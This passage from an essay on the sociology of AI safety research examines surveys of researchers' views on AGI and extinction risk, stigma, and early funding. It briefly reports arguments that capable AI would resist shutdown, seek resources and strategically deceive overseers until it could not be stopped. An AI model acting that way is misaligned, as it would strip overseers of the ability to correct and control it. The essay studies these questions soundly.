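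Etzioni also held that intelligence is not the same as autonomy, so a system could be extremely capable without pursuing anything on its own. One worried commenter in the forum thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* conceded that their side had relied on vivid scenarios and had not rigorously shown that intelligence and autonomy go together. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how people and machines form concepts, objected to the scenarios themselves. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a response to Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Mitchell (2019) argued that scenarios in which superhuman machines catastrophically misread human wishes rest on flawed intuitions about what intelligence is.

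### Surveys before 2021

Ng, Etzioni, LeCun and Mitchell were prominent, but their views may not have been typical. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) was an early attempt to find out what experts more broadly believed. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups. Respondents put the chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

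The sample was a poor guide to ordinary academics. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that the largest group of the 170 respondents was 72 people at a conference on AGI, who presumably attended because they took AGI seriously. Only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a much better survey in May and June 2016. It contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS) conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 responses, a rate of 21%, mostly from academics. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people with strong views about AI risk had no special reason to open it. Respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average, compared with 11.1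 for a sample of those who did not respond, so the professors who decide what students work on may be a little underrepresented.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, so the typical respondent did not share Ng's view that AGI was hundreds of years away. Respondents who had been undergraduates in North America were more doubtful. They put the 50% date 74 years away, compared with 30 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia.

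These dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that when the group asked some participants about machines doing every job, rather than every task, the median year for an even chance moved from 40 years away to 90, even though a machine that can do every task can also do every job. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance within twenty years fell from 10% to 0.01%. Few respondents can have been basing their careers on a settled timeline.

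Participants then had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and for "extremely good" it was 20%. The 5% does not support strong conclusions, because people given five boxes may feel they should put something in each, and AI Impacts itself allowed that the figure might come from a misuse of small probabilities.

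The most useful questions were about Russell's argument, which participants read in an excerpt. Russell argues that a machine's goals may not match human values, that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and acquire resources, and that a system told to optimise some variables will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a planner told to minimise travel time, but not told to limit noise, may route a motorway past a hospital. The table shows the answers to these questions and to a separate one about safety research in general.

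| Question | Lowest answer | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 11% not a real problem | 19% not important | 31% moderately important | 34% very important | 5% among the most important in the field |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | 22% much less | 41% less | 28% as valuable | 7% more | 1.4% much more |
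| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | 7% much easier | 19% easier | 42% as hard | 23% harder | 10% much harder |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | 5% much less | 6% less | 41% about the same | 35% more | 12% much more |

AI Impacts read this as broad support for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. The premises did have broad support, since 70% thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems. These figures add up to 133%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 33% thought the problem was important but that working on it now was a relatively poor use of time, a view much closer to Ng's than to Russell's.

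The support for safety research in general is also weaker evidence of concern about existential risk than it looks, because AI Impacts defined safety research to include interpretability, formal verification (proving that software does what it should) and policy research as well as work on existential risk. Someone who wanted more research on explaining medical software could correctly have answered "more".

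AI Impacts also asked what people worried about AI had got wrong, and 74 respondents named a misunderstanding. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, while only two said that people overestimate it. Eleven objected to the idea that AI would control us or come into conflict with us. Because the question asked for worried people's mistakes, the answers don't measure how common these views were, but they do show that some respondents, and not just well-known figures, thought that AGI was far away or that AI would be safe by default.

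Etzioni ran his own poll in March 2016 because he thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong experts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it to 193 of its fellows, people recognized for long records of significant work. They were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked only when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

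Etzioni took this to mean that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not asked about threats. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning counted him as unworried, which was wrong. That answer also covered both people who expected superintelligence in thirty years and people who expected it in three thousand. Etzioni replied that claims about risk should rest on data and that his article had provided some. His data mainly supported the narrower claim that a quarter of these senior researchers thought superintelligence would never come, which made the rest of the argument irrelevant to them.

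Forecasts of human-level AI had changed little by late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) surveyed AI and machine learning researchers that autumn, including some who had answered the 2016 survey. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every or almost every task that humans can do, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. Forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier. Respondents were markedly optimistic about what human-level AI would do for society, and the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, on a similar but not identical question, was 2%.

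### Interviews and surveys after 2020

Surveys like these show little about how people would explain their answers. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a researcher interested in how to bring people into AI safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. GPT-3 had been out for nearly two years by then, so the interviewees probably expressed more belief in AGI than they would have in 2019.

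At some point in the conversation, 75% of interviewees said they expected AGI eventually. Of these, 32% said within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years and 18% said more than 200, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.) So only about a quarter of all interviewees expected AGI within 50 years. Another 22% thought it would never happen, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. Nine of the 30 people who said "never" at some point also gave a date.

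Gates then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Opinion was split on both. Some doubters thought that normal AI development would solve alignment, or that testing would catch the failures before release. Others said that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that humans have alignment problems too. People who objected to the shutdown argument mostly said that nobody would design the objective that way, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. LeCun could give similar replies to the coffee example. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse of AI, and 11 thought other large risks were more serious.

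People must hear of an idea before they can believe it, and awareness of some terms was fairly low. While 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates 2022) lists 13 of the 55 with a recorded answer as potentially interested, three as already doing such work and 35 as saying no, and doesn't account for the other four. Almost all of the 13 said they would need more information, a specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no tended to say that it wasn't their problem, given their other priorities and skills, or that they would want to see examples of the risk in existing systems.

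The 24% share (13 of 55) is too high as an estimate for researchers in general. Gates tended not to ask people who thought that AGI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. If none of those people would have been interested, the share falls to 13 of 97, or about 13%. Gates had also just spent most of an hour presenting arguments for concern, and some people may have expressed interest out of politeness.

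Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with machine learning experience how far they agreed with nine statements drawn from transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews. He had emailed 1,090 people, so about 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that also funded the study.

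In this group, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI, or they may have agreed readily because doing so didn't commit anyone to act.

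Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, as had 70% of the academics. People who knew the term better were somewhat less inclined to say that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off (a correlation of −0.30) or that the risks are overstated (−0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That may be right, but people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample would also produce some of the correlation. Familiarity was not significantly related to thinking AGI is too far away. When Field gave participants a short text to read (one of the texts was by Russell), their views changed slightly if at all.

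AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and again in autumn 2023, when it had about four times as many participants as in 2022. In 2022 the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, though 48% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and a quarter put it at zero. Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents to the large AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Because the median did not rise between 2016 and 2022, it is harder to attribute later growth in safety research to a general rise in fear.

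### How much of the shortage doubt explains

Everyone who answered the 2016 questions about Russell's argument had just read it, so their answers roughly measure one input to the hurdle model, the share of people who believe the case among those who have heard it. That share depends on how strongly someone must agree to count as believing. The earlier estimate for 2019 was one existential-risk-motivated academic for every 430 NeurIPS authors.

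| Who counts as a believer | Share in 2016 | Factor left for the other hurdles |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks work on the problem at least as valuable as other work | 36% | about 160 |
| Thinks work on it more valuable than other work | 8.4% | about 36 |
| Thinks it among the most important problems in the field | 5% | about 21 |

On the middle definition, about 1 researcher in 12 was a believer. If every researcher had become a believer and nothing else had changed, the field would have been roughly twelve times larger, which would make doubt a very strong explanation. The field would still have been small, because something else kept out about 35 of every 36 believers. The two samples don't match exactly, and undercounting hidden sympathisers would inflate the last column, but tripling the number of academics, as before, still leaves a factor of 12 there.

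One reply is that people can approve of research without choosing to do it. Machine learning contains hundreds of problems, and a person who thinks one of them is as valuable as the rest has no particular reason to pick it. If there were 430 equally attractive problems, each would get 1 researcher in 430. Low participation among the 28% who rated the work exactly as valuable as other work therefore needs no special explanation. The 8.4% who rated it higher are harder to explain this way, but they too may have had reasons to stay in their own fields. A specialist in computer vision may well think malaria research is more valuable and still stay in computer vision because she is good at it.

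Gates's results support this reply. Willingness to work on alignment was only weakly related to agreement with the arguments, and seemed to depend more on whether people were free to take up something new and could see a project close to their existing work. When Gates wrote to participants five or six months later, 12 of the 82 who answered said that the interview had led them to do something new at work, and none of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research at the time. If stated interest predicts so little, agreeing in a survey that "society should prioritise this more" probably predicts even less. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* adds that someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may still not support safety research, because they may think the situation is hopeless.

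Doubt still explains much of the inaction. Gates found that expecting AGI was close to a prerequisite for concern, and that people with shorter timelines were more interested in alignment research. The three interviewees who already worked on alignment all expected AGI within 50 years and accepted both arguments. That is a small sample, but it is consistent with the idea that people need conviction to change careers, and that a vague 5% chance doesn't provide it.

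Researchers' careers may also shape their beliefs. Researchers whose grants and reputations depend on making AI more capable have a reason to find the danger remote, just as people paid by safety organisations have a reason to find it near. If this effect is large, some of the doubt in the surveys comes from what universities and conferences reward, and the calculation above attributes to belief some of what incentives caused.

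The evidence that money biased researchers' judgement is mixed. In Field's survey, industry researchers were the most inclined to say that people overstate the risks, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But people also choose jobs that suit their beliefs, as safety researchers surely did. Gates found no difference between academics and industry researchers in sympathy for the arguments, and in the 2022 AI Impacts data industry researchers were more worried than academics, the opposite of what we would expect if money biased judgement in a simple way.

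Careers could have a more modest effect on belief by influencing which questions people thought about. A researcher with a conference deadline had no professional reason to think much about when human-level machines would arrive, and in the 2016 survey a third of respondents said they had thought about this only a little or very little.

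## Stigma around talk of general AI

In much of computer science, talking about AGI made a researcher look naive, and warning that it might kill everyone looked worse. If this kept academics who thought the danger was real from saying so, each would have seen little sign that colleagues shared the worry, and the subject would have seemed even less respectable than it was.

### Why AGI was an embarrassing subject

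AI researchers had promised general intelligence before, and their failure to deliver it had hurt the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The programs of the time could prove theorems and solve puzzles but struggled with ordinary language and vision, and in the 1970s the British and American governments cut their funding. A second boom, in expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, began and collapsed in the 1980s. People in the field call these collapses AI winters. Some of the senior professors in 2015 had lived through one, though students starting doctorates that year had not.

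In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author Thomas Woodside thought the AI winter had made talking about AGI less acceptable. They contrasted AI with physics, where people can speculate about strange long-term possibilities without hurting their reputations. They thought AGI was more like nuclear fusion, a field with a long history of overpromising.

Some researchers expected another AI winter. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of those who took a side, 30% expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62% expected this within thirty. Some may have expected a few rich companies to take over the work, or NLP to merge with the rest of AI, without thinking that the field was overpromising again.

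Most AI researchers could avoid the embarrassment by leaving AGI out. A paper on image recognition can report that a program labels photographs better than the last one did, whatever its author hopes the work will lead to. The argument for extinction risk is much harder to make without mentioning AGI, because it usually starts from the premise of a machine that can outthink people. The conclusion also sounded like science fiction, which Critch and Krueger gave as one of four reasons for academics' reluctance to write about the subject.

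The stigma was weaker in companies. DeepMind and OpenAI openly said they were trying to build AGI, and Hendrycks and Woodside thought the term had become somewhat more acceptable in industry than in universities. This makes sense if the risk was to reputation, since an investor may like a bold promise that a reviewer would hold against a paper. But by the late 2010s academics were regularly reading papers from respected laboratories whose stated goal was AGI, so the term can't have been unmentionable.

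### How silence could sustain itself

Michael and colleagues give the example of an early-career researcher who thinks a topic is important but avoids it because they believe the community doesn't value it and a paper on it would be hard to get through review. If that belief is wrong, the researcher may never find out.

Suppose, for illustration, that 6 of the 20 people in a department privately take extinction risk seriously, and that each would say so if they knew of 4 colleagues who agreed. Each of the six has five such colleagues, so all six would speak up if they knew about one another. But nobody has spoken, so each knows of no allies and keeps quiet. If two of them spoke anyway, the other four would know of only two allies and stay quiet, and the department would still look as if only two people were worried. If four spoke anyway, the last two would join them.

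Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It would help explain how a subject could go from disreputable to ordinary within a few years, since a small push can lead many people to voice agreement they had kept to themselves. It requires people to underestimate how many of their colleagues agree with them, which a survey can measure.

### What the witnesses remember

Krueger's 2026 memoir gives the fullest account of how attitudes changed. When he entered the field, he found that researchers weren't thinking about extinction at all. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, many AI researchers criticised the book, often dismissing it as "philosophy", and people openly mocked Krueger's concerns. By 2016 attitudes had softened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared that year, and a top machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety.

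The new politeness puzzled Krueger. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool and start describing their own work on, say, computer vision. When he asked whether they were worried too, they would say they didn't really think about it. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and politely trying not to hear about his beliefs.

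Hendrycks and Woodside gave a gloomier account of a later period. In 2022 they called "safety" and "value alignment" toxic words, and said researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as unserious or science fiction. They thought "safety" was becoming more normal because people associated it with respectable topics such as adversarial robustness and reliability. They said their description rested mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience. Their account is compatible with Krueger's, since people may be polite to a colleague's face about a subject they mock elsewhere.

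Naomi Saphra, a machine learning researcher, has compared the safety community's outreach to religious recruitment. If other academics felt the same way, some of their discomfort came from how advocates approached them and might have remained even if AGI had been a respectable subject.

Most of these witnesses are safety advocates, so they are more likely than other people to remember being brushed off. They may also prefer to think that an audience they failed to persuade was afraid to agree. I would therefore trust their accounts of what people said to them more than their explanations of why people said it.

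### A paper with two justifications

Publications by researchers worried about existential risk are better evidence of the stigma than their recollections. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* left out a full discussion of existential risk because of its academic audience. Hendrycks explained this in a forum post that covers many of the same problems for readers worried about extinction. The post supports research on honesty, for example, on the grounds that a model capable of strategic deception could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. It also describes "faithful outputs" as a very easy sell to machine learning researchers. One could therefore recommend the same work to both audiences for different reasons.

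This is good evidence that at least one worried researcher expected to be penalized for being frank. It doesn't show that the researcher's three co-authors, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, shared the worry or left it out for the same reason. It also doesn't distinguish stigma from disbelief, since a sensible author would also leave out an argument that readers would find unconvincing.

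Hendrycks expected a penalty for stating his motive, so he left it out of the paper, but he still published the research agenda. In his case, stigma made existential-risk-motivated research harder to see but did not reduce the amount of it. Hiding the motive may still have had a downside for others. A worried student who read the paper would not have learned that Hendrycks was worried too, and pluralistic ignorance persists when people hide their concerns in this way.

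### Whether researchers misjudged one another

The survey that Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022 comes close to a direct test. Its results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years, 73% of them academics. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of researchers like themselves would agree with each one, choosing from five bands of 20 percentage points. The conference version of the paper (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) lists the actual agreement and the average guess for every statement, including four about AGI and major risks.

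| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

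The guesses for AGI and catastrophe were almost exactly right. They should have been well below the real figures if worried researchers had been hiding their concerns from one another. The only large gap is for the Industrial Revolution statement, and it is about the size one would expect for any popular opinion in this survey, because guesses tended towards the middle whatever the subject. For example, 72% said that the field focuses too much on scaling up models, but the average guess was 58%. Similarly, 74% said that ethics can conflict with scientific progress, but the average guess was 59%.

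The method did detect hidden agreement on other questions. While 82% of respondents wanted NLP to draw more on neighbouring sciences, they guessed on average that 53% did. And 88% thought the field focuses too much on benchmark performance, but the average guess was 65%. In 2022, then, NLP researchers underestimated their colleagues' dissatisfaction with the focus on benchmarks much more than their colleagues' concern about AGI.

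One commenter in an online discussion of the results had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or think it could be catastrophic. This is only one comment, but people in the safety community may have overestimated academics' hostility more than academics themselves did.

The survey has several weaknesses as evidence about the years before 2021. GPT-3 had revived discussion of AGI before the survey, so concern that was once hidden may already have come into the open. Only about 5% of the people who qualified responded, and over three quarters of the respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter, where they would have seen colleagues arguing about AGI. The catastrophe figure is also hard to interpret, because someone could agree that a disaster is "plausible" while thinking it very unlikely, and some respondents said they would have agreed if the wording had been milder than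 "all-out nuclear war". Michael and colleagues treat the answers as something between sincere belief and a signal of which camp a person belongs to.

Researchers who guess their colleagues' opinions accurately may still avoid mentioning catastrophic risk. If reviewers resemble these respondents, 64% of whom rejected the catastrophe statement, at least two of three chosen at random would be doubters about 70% of the time. Not every doubter would reject a paper that relies on catastrophic risk, but an author could still decide to leave the risk out. Publicizing the survey results would not change that decision, because the author already knows that most reviewers disagree.

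### Telling stigma from disbelief

Stigma and honest disbelief both lead to silence, but stigma should also have two effects that disbelief gives no reason to expect. If stigma was the main obstacle, researchers should have been more worried in private than in public, and tenured professors should have been more open than people who still needed a permanent job.

Some evidence suggests a gap between private and public views. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that the survey's respondents gave higher risk estimates than people had previously given in public. The commenter found it plausible that people feel some pressure not to state high probabilities publicly, so as not to seem weird. The commenter also considered chance and an unusually pessimistic set of respondents, but doubted that these could explain so large a difference.

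The 2016 AI Impacts survey is more informative about ordinary researchers. Most respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important, a much friendlier response than the mockery Krueger reports, but most also rated work on it below work on other problems in AI. Someone who held both views would probably have behaved like the strangers Krueger describes, who called his work cool and went back to computer vision. Krueger felt treated like a cult member, but such people may often have sincerely thought the problem was real but less urgent than other work.

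The evidence from tenured professors is also mixed. Russell spoke about the risk on a panel at IJCAI, a major AI conference, in 2013, and published a warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in April 2014. If stigma was holding others back, one would expect someone like Russell, with a secure job and an established reputation, to speak first. Speaking out did hurt his standing with some people. Krueger recalls that those around him dismissed Russell as a researcher in "good old-fashioned AI", the older approaches that machine learning had displaced. Russell still got the grant for his Berkeley centre in 2016.

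If many tenured professors had been privately worried, however, more of them would probably have followed him. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning, had as much protection as anyone, and in Krueger's account all three played down the risk. Bengio fairly soon went from more or less dismissing it as nonsense to calling it a valid concern that a few people should think about, although he still saw more pressing problems. Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, but language models had improved enormously by then, so they seem more likely to have changed their minds than to have revealed a worry they had long hidden.

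Tenure is an imperfect test because tenured professors still need grants, and their students still need jobs. By the time professors get tenure, they have usually also spent a decade or more becoming expert in something else. This could explain why few professors changed their research, but it is a weaker reason for not mentioning a serious worry in a talk or an interview, which requires far less sacrifice.

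### Weak arguments or a taboo subject

Some critics would say that academics rejected the arguments for AI risk because the arguments were weak. Etzioni, LeCun and Mitchell all published reasons for their doubts, and LeCun debated Russell in public. People don't usually discuss a subject so openly if they consider it unmentionable. Hendrycks and Woodside partly supported the critics. They wrote that safety researchers had produced few high-quality works and complained a lot relative to what they contributed, which made the community rather unlikable. Hendrycks and Woodside belonged to that community, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

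Krueger, however, thinks none of the objections to *Superintelligence* were very good, and that calling the book philosophy did not answer its arguments. He also has a point about Russell's critics, since the kind of AI Russell had worked on has no bearing on whether a capable machine would resist being switched off. A reader might reasonably trust a deep learning expert more on how soon such machines will arrive, but Russell's argument was mainly about what they would do.

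It is hard to find a case that cleanly separates the two explanations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* got a better reception than *Superintelligence*, perhaps because it was more rigorous by machine learning standards or perhaps because it focused less on superintelligence. Russell's experience is a little more useful, because his argument was close to Bostrom's. Most researchers who read it in the 2016 survey saw some merit in it. So at least some of the hostility was probably directed at the people making the argument, or at their language, and a plain statement from a respected computer scientist could avoid it. Respondents still ranked the work below other research, and embarrassment is a poor explanation for that because no colleague would see their answers.

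### How much stigma could explain

No survey measured how many believers avoided safety research because of what colleagues might think, but the hurdle model allows a rough estimate. If believers are the people who rated work on Russell's problem above other AI research in 2016, there were about 36 of them for every academic known to be doing existential-risk-motivated work. If the four hurdles of awareness, openness, support and publication were equally hard to clear, about 41% of people would have cleared each one, and removing stigma alone would have made the field about 2.4 times larger. If the true number of academics was three times the count, because many kept their motive to themselves, removing stigma would have made the field about 1.9 times larger.

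Stigma probably explains less than an equal share of the lack of research after 2016. By then, people had mostly stopped mocking the topic and were polite about it instead, at least where Krueger was. Fear of embarrassment was also not among the usual reasons researchers gave Gates in 2022 for not working on alignment, though people may be reluctant to admit to it. Before 2016, stigma's share could easily have been larger.

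The stigma also affected some kinds of research more than others. A researcher worried about extinction could publish work on robustness under that name without ever mentioning AGI. There was no similarly respectable label for work on agent foundations, which included asking how a machine much smarter than its overseers would treat its off switch.

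## Too little money and too few advisors

A student who believed in the danger and was willing to say so still needed an income and a supervisor. In American computer science departments, the supervisor usually provides the income. A professor wins a grant to study a topic and uses it to pay doctoral students, who mostly work on that topic. After about five years they graduate with papers on it. A few become professors, apply for grants on the same topic and take on their own students. Funding agencies also ask them to referee new proposals, which gives established topics sympathetic reviewers that new topics lack.

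### Why a field without professors starts slowly

Suppose that in 2015 three professors are willing to supervise existential-risk-motivated research, and each takes on five students that year. If 100 students want to do this work, 85 have to do something else. The fifteen who get places graduate in 2020. If one in five finds a faculty job after two more years of research, three new professors start in 2022, and their first students graduate in 2027. The field has grown from three professors to six in seven years, and it would have grown no faster if 1,000 students had been interested.

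Extra money helps only so much, because each professor can supervise a limited number of people. A donor who wants quick results can instead pay professors in neighbouring fields to change topic. These professors already have laboratories and students, so work can start within months. But they built their careers on something else, and they may take the grant and carry on much as before.

### Money before 2021

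The best figures for the early years come from Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017). He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, so his figures, unlike most counts of papers, take motive into account. The table gives them in millions of dollars.

| Year | Technical work at universities | Technical work at companies | Technical work at non-profits | Whole field, with strategy, ethics and outreach |
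|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 3.28 |
| 2016 | 1.22 | 1.60 | 1.84 | 6.56 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 1.48 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 9.09 |

The zeros for universities are probably a little too low, because Farquhar counted Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under strategy and could not count the hours that worried professors took from other projects. Still, he found no dedicated university money for technical work before 2016.

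Leech quoted the last total, $9.09 million, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* and dated it to 2018, but it is a forecast for 2017 that Farquhar made in February of that year and called a very loose guess. The forecast leaves out a centre that Yoshua Bengio was planning and the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants. Farquhar's article also gives a total of $10.5 million for 2017, partly because its charts include a guess of $1 million for a charity that teaches reasoning skills.

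A doctoral student costs roughly $100,000 a year, including tuition and university charges, so $9.09 million would pay for about 91 student-years. But most of that money was never available to students. The $1.48 million forecast worldwide for technical work at universities would pay for about 15 student-years. A typical US computer science grant is around $500,000, usually spread over three years, so the same $1.48 million would keep about nine such grants running. One research group at a large department could reasonably have that many projects.

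The money also came in small amounts. Critch's *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI* used Farquhar's database to count about $5 million a year of technical research, spread over 24 projects with a median annual budget of $100,000. The typical project could therefore afford about one student. MIRI did better by appealing to the public. Its 2017 fundraiser brought in $2.5 million from 341 donors, according to a newsletter republished by the Future of Life Institute. That was more than the forecast for technical work at all universities that year.

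*Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy began to increase its giving considerably around 2016. It then became the main funder. Its grant to Russell's Berkeley centre was by far its largest up to that time. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk at around $7.5 million as of October 2016, so nearly three quarters of the money had gone to that one centre. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave groups at Montreal, Stanford and Berkeley between about $1 million and $2.5 million each. That year it committed $30 million to OpenAI, far more than it had given to any university.

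In 2018 Open Philanthropy started a fellowship for doctoral students in AI, with seven students in the first class. A fellowship pays the student directly, so a student who wants to work on safety doesn't need funding from a professor's grant. The student still needs the professor's consent and an advisor who knows enough about the subject to help.

By the end of the decade there was much more money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, first written in 2023, cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. These estimates don't cover exactly the same spending as Farquhar's, but the first suggests that spending grew about fourfold in two years.

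If money had been the only obstacle, academic research should also have grown a lot, after a delay for hiring and training. The number of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences did nearly triple between 2019 and 2020, but this could be a delayed effect of the grants or a result of the popularity of adversarial robustness.

### Government money for neighbouring topics

Before 2021, no US government programme was dedicated to existential risk from AI, and the National Science Foundation did not start its safety programme until 2023. The closest programmes came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US armed forces. In 2016 DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI, meaning systems whose users can understand why they reached a decision. Its later Assured Autonomy programme funded research on ways to guarantee that vehicles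 and other machines that learn would keep operating safely.

A professor worried about extinction could apply to either programme and hope the methods would carry over to much more capable systems, but the work would usually have been adjacent safety work. A proposal on agent foundations, for example, was unlikely to fit a call about military vehicles.

Academics did have some influence on what agencies asked for. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) recounts that a National Science Foundation official contacted Russell, partly because of the 2015 open letter on research priorities. Russell then argued for including language similar to the letter's in an agency call for proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy concluded that professors like him might have more influence on agencies than it had assumed. It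 also thought that DARPA's explainability programme might be related to the publicity around AI risk, but had no specific evidence of this.

One well-known professor can change the wording of a call for proposals, but funding agencies rely on panels of referees to choose the winners, and hardly any referees shared Russell's concerns.

### The 2015 grants as a test of demand

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy considered the grants the institute then offered to be the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. This makes the call for proposals a fairly good test, because if many academics had wanted to do such work and lacked only the money, they should have applied.

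About 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grant program, requesting roughly $100 million in total (*AI grant results*, 2015). The institute seemed surprised by this response, given the short notice and unusual topic. It invited the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, and in July it chose 37 projects to receive about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, *And the winners are*, 2015). The institute's later archive, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. About one in eight applicants received a grant, and the grants came to about 7% of the money requested.

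Academics were not necessarily ready to do another $93 million of research on extinction risk, because the call was for work that would keep AI "robust and beneficial", which covered law, economics and autonomous weapons as well as computer science. The largest award, $1.5 million according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quotes Nick Bostrom's plans for it, which concern strategy and policy. Another grant went to AI Impacts, which ran the 2016 survey of researchers. In Farquhar's database, about 20 of the 37 projects count as technical research at academic institutions.

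Academics also apply for money because it is available. A computer scientist who works on verifying software could see a new funding call on robust AI, notice that it fits their work, and spend a week on a short proposal without having any view about extinction.

Open Philanthropy's decision is a better guide to the shortfall than the total that applicants requested. Its staff read the first-round proposals and decided that the $6 million set aside from Musk's gift would leave some promising ones unfunded. They added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the review panel considered among the strongest. By the panel's standards, then, the shortfall was a little over $1 million. The institute had also kept about $4 million of Musk's money for later.

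Those standards were less firm than they sound. Dario Amodei, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed the ten would not have advanced without him. If so, more than a tenth of the winning projects depended on one reviewer's opinion, and other good proposals may have failed because nobody argued for them.

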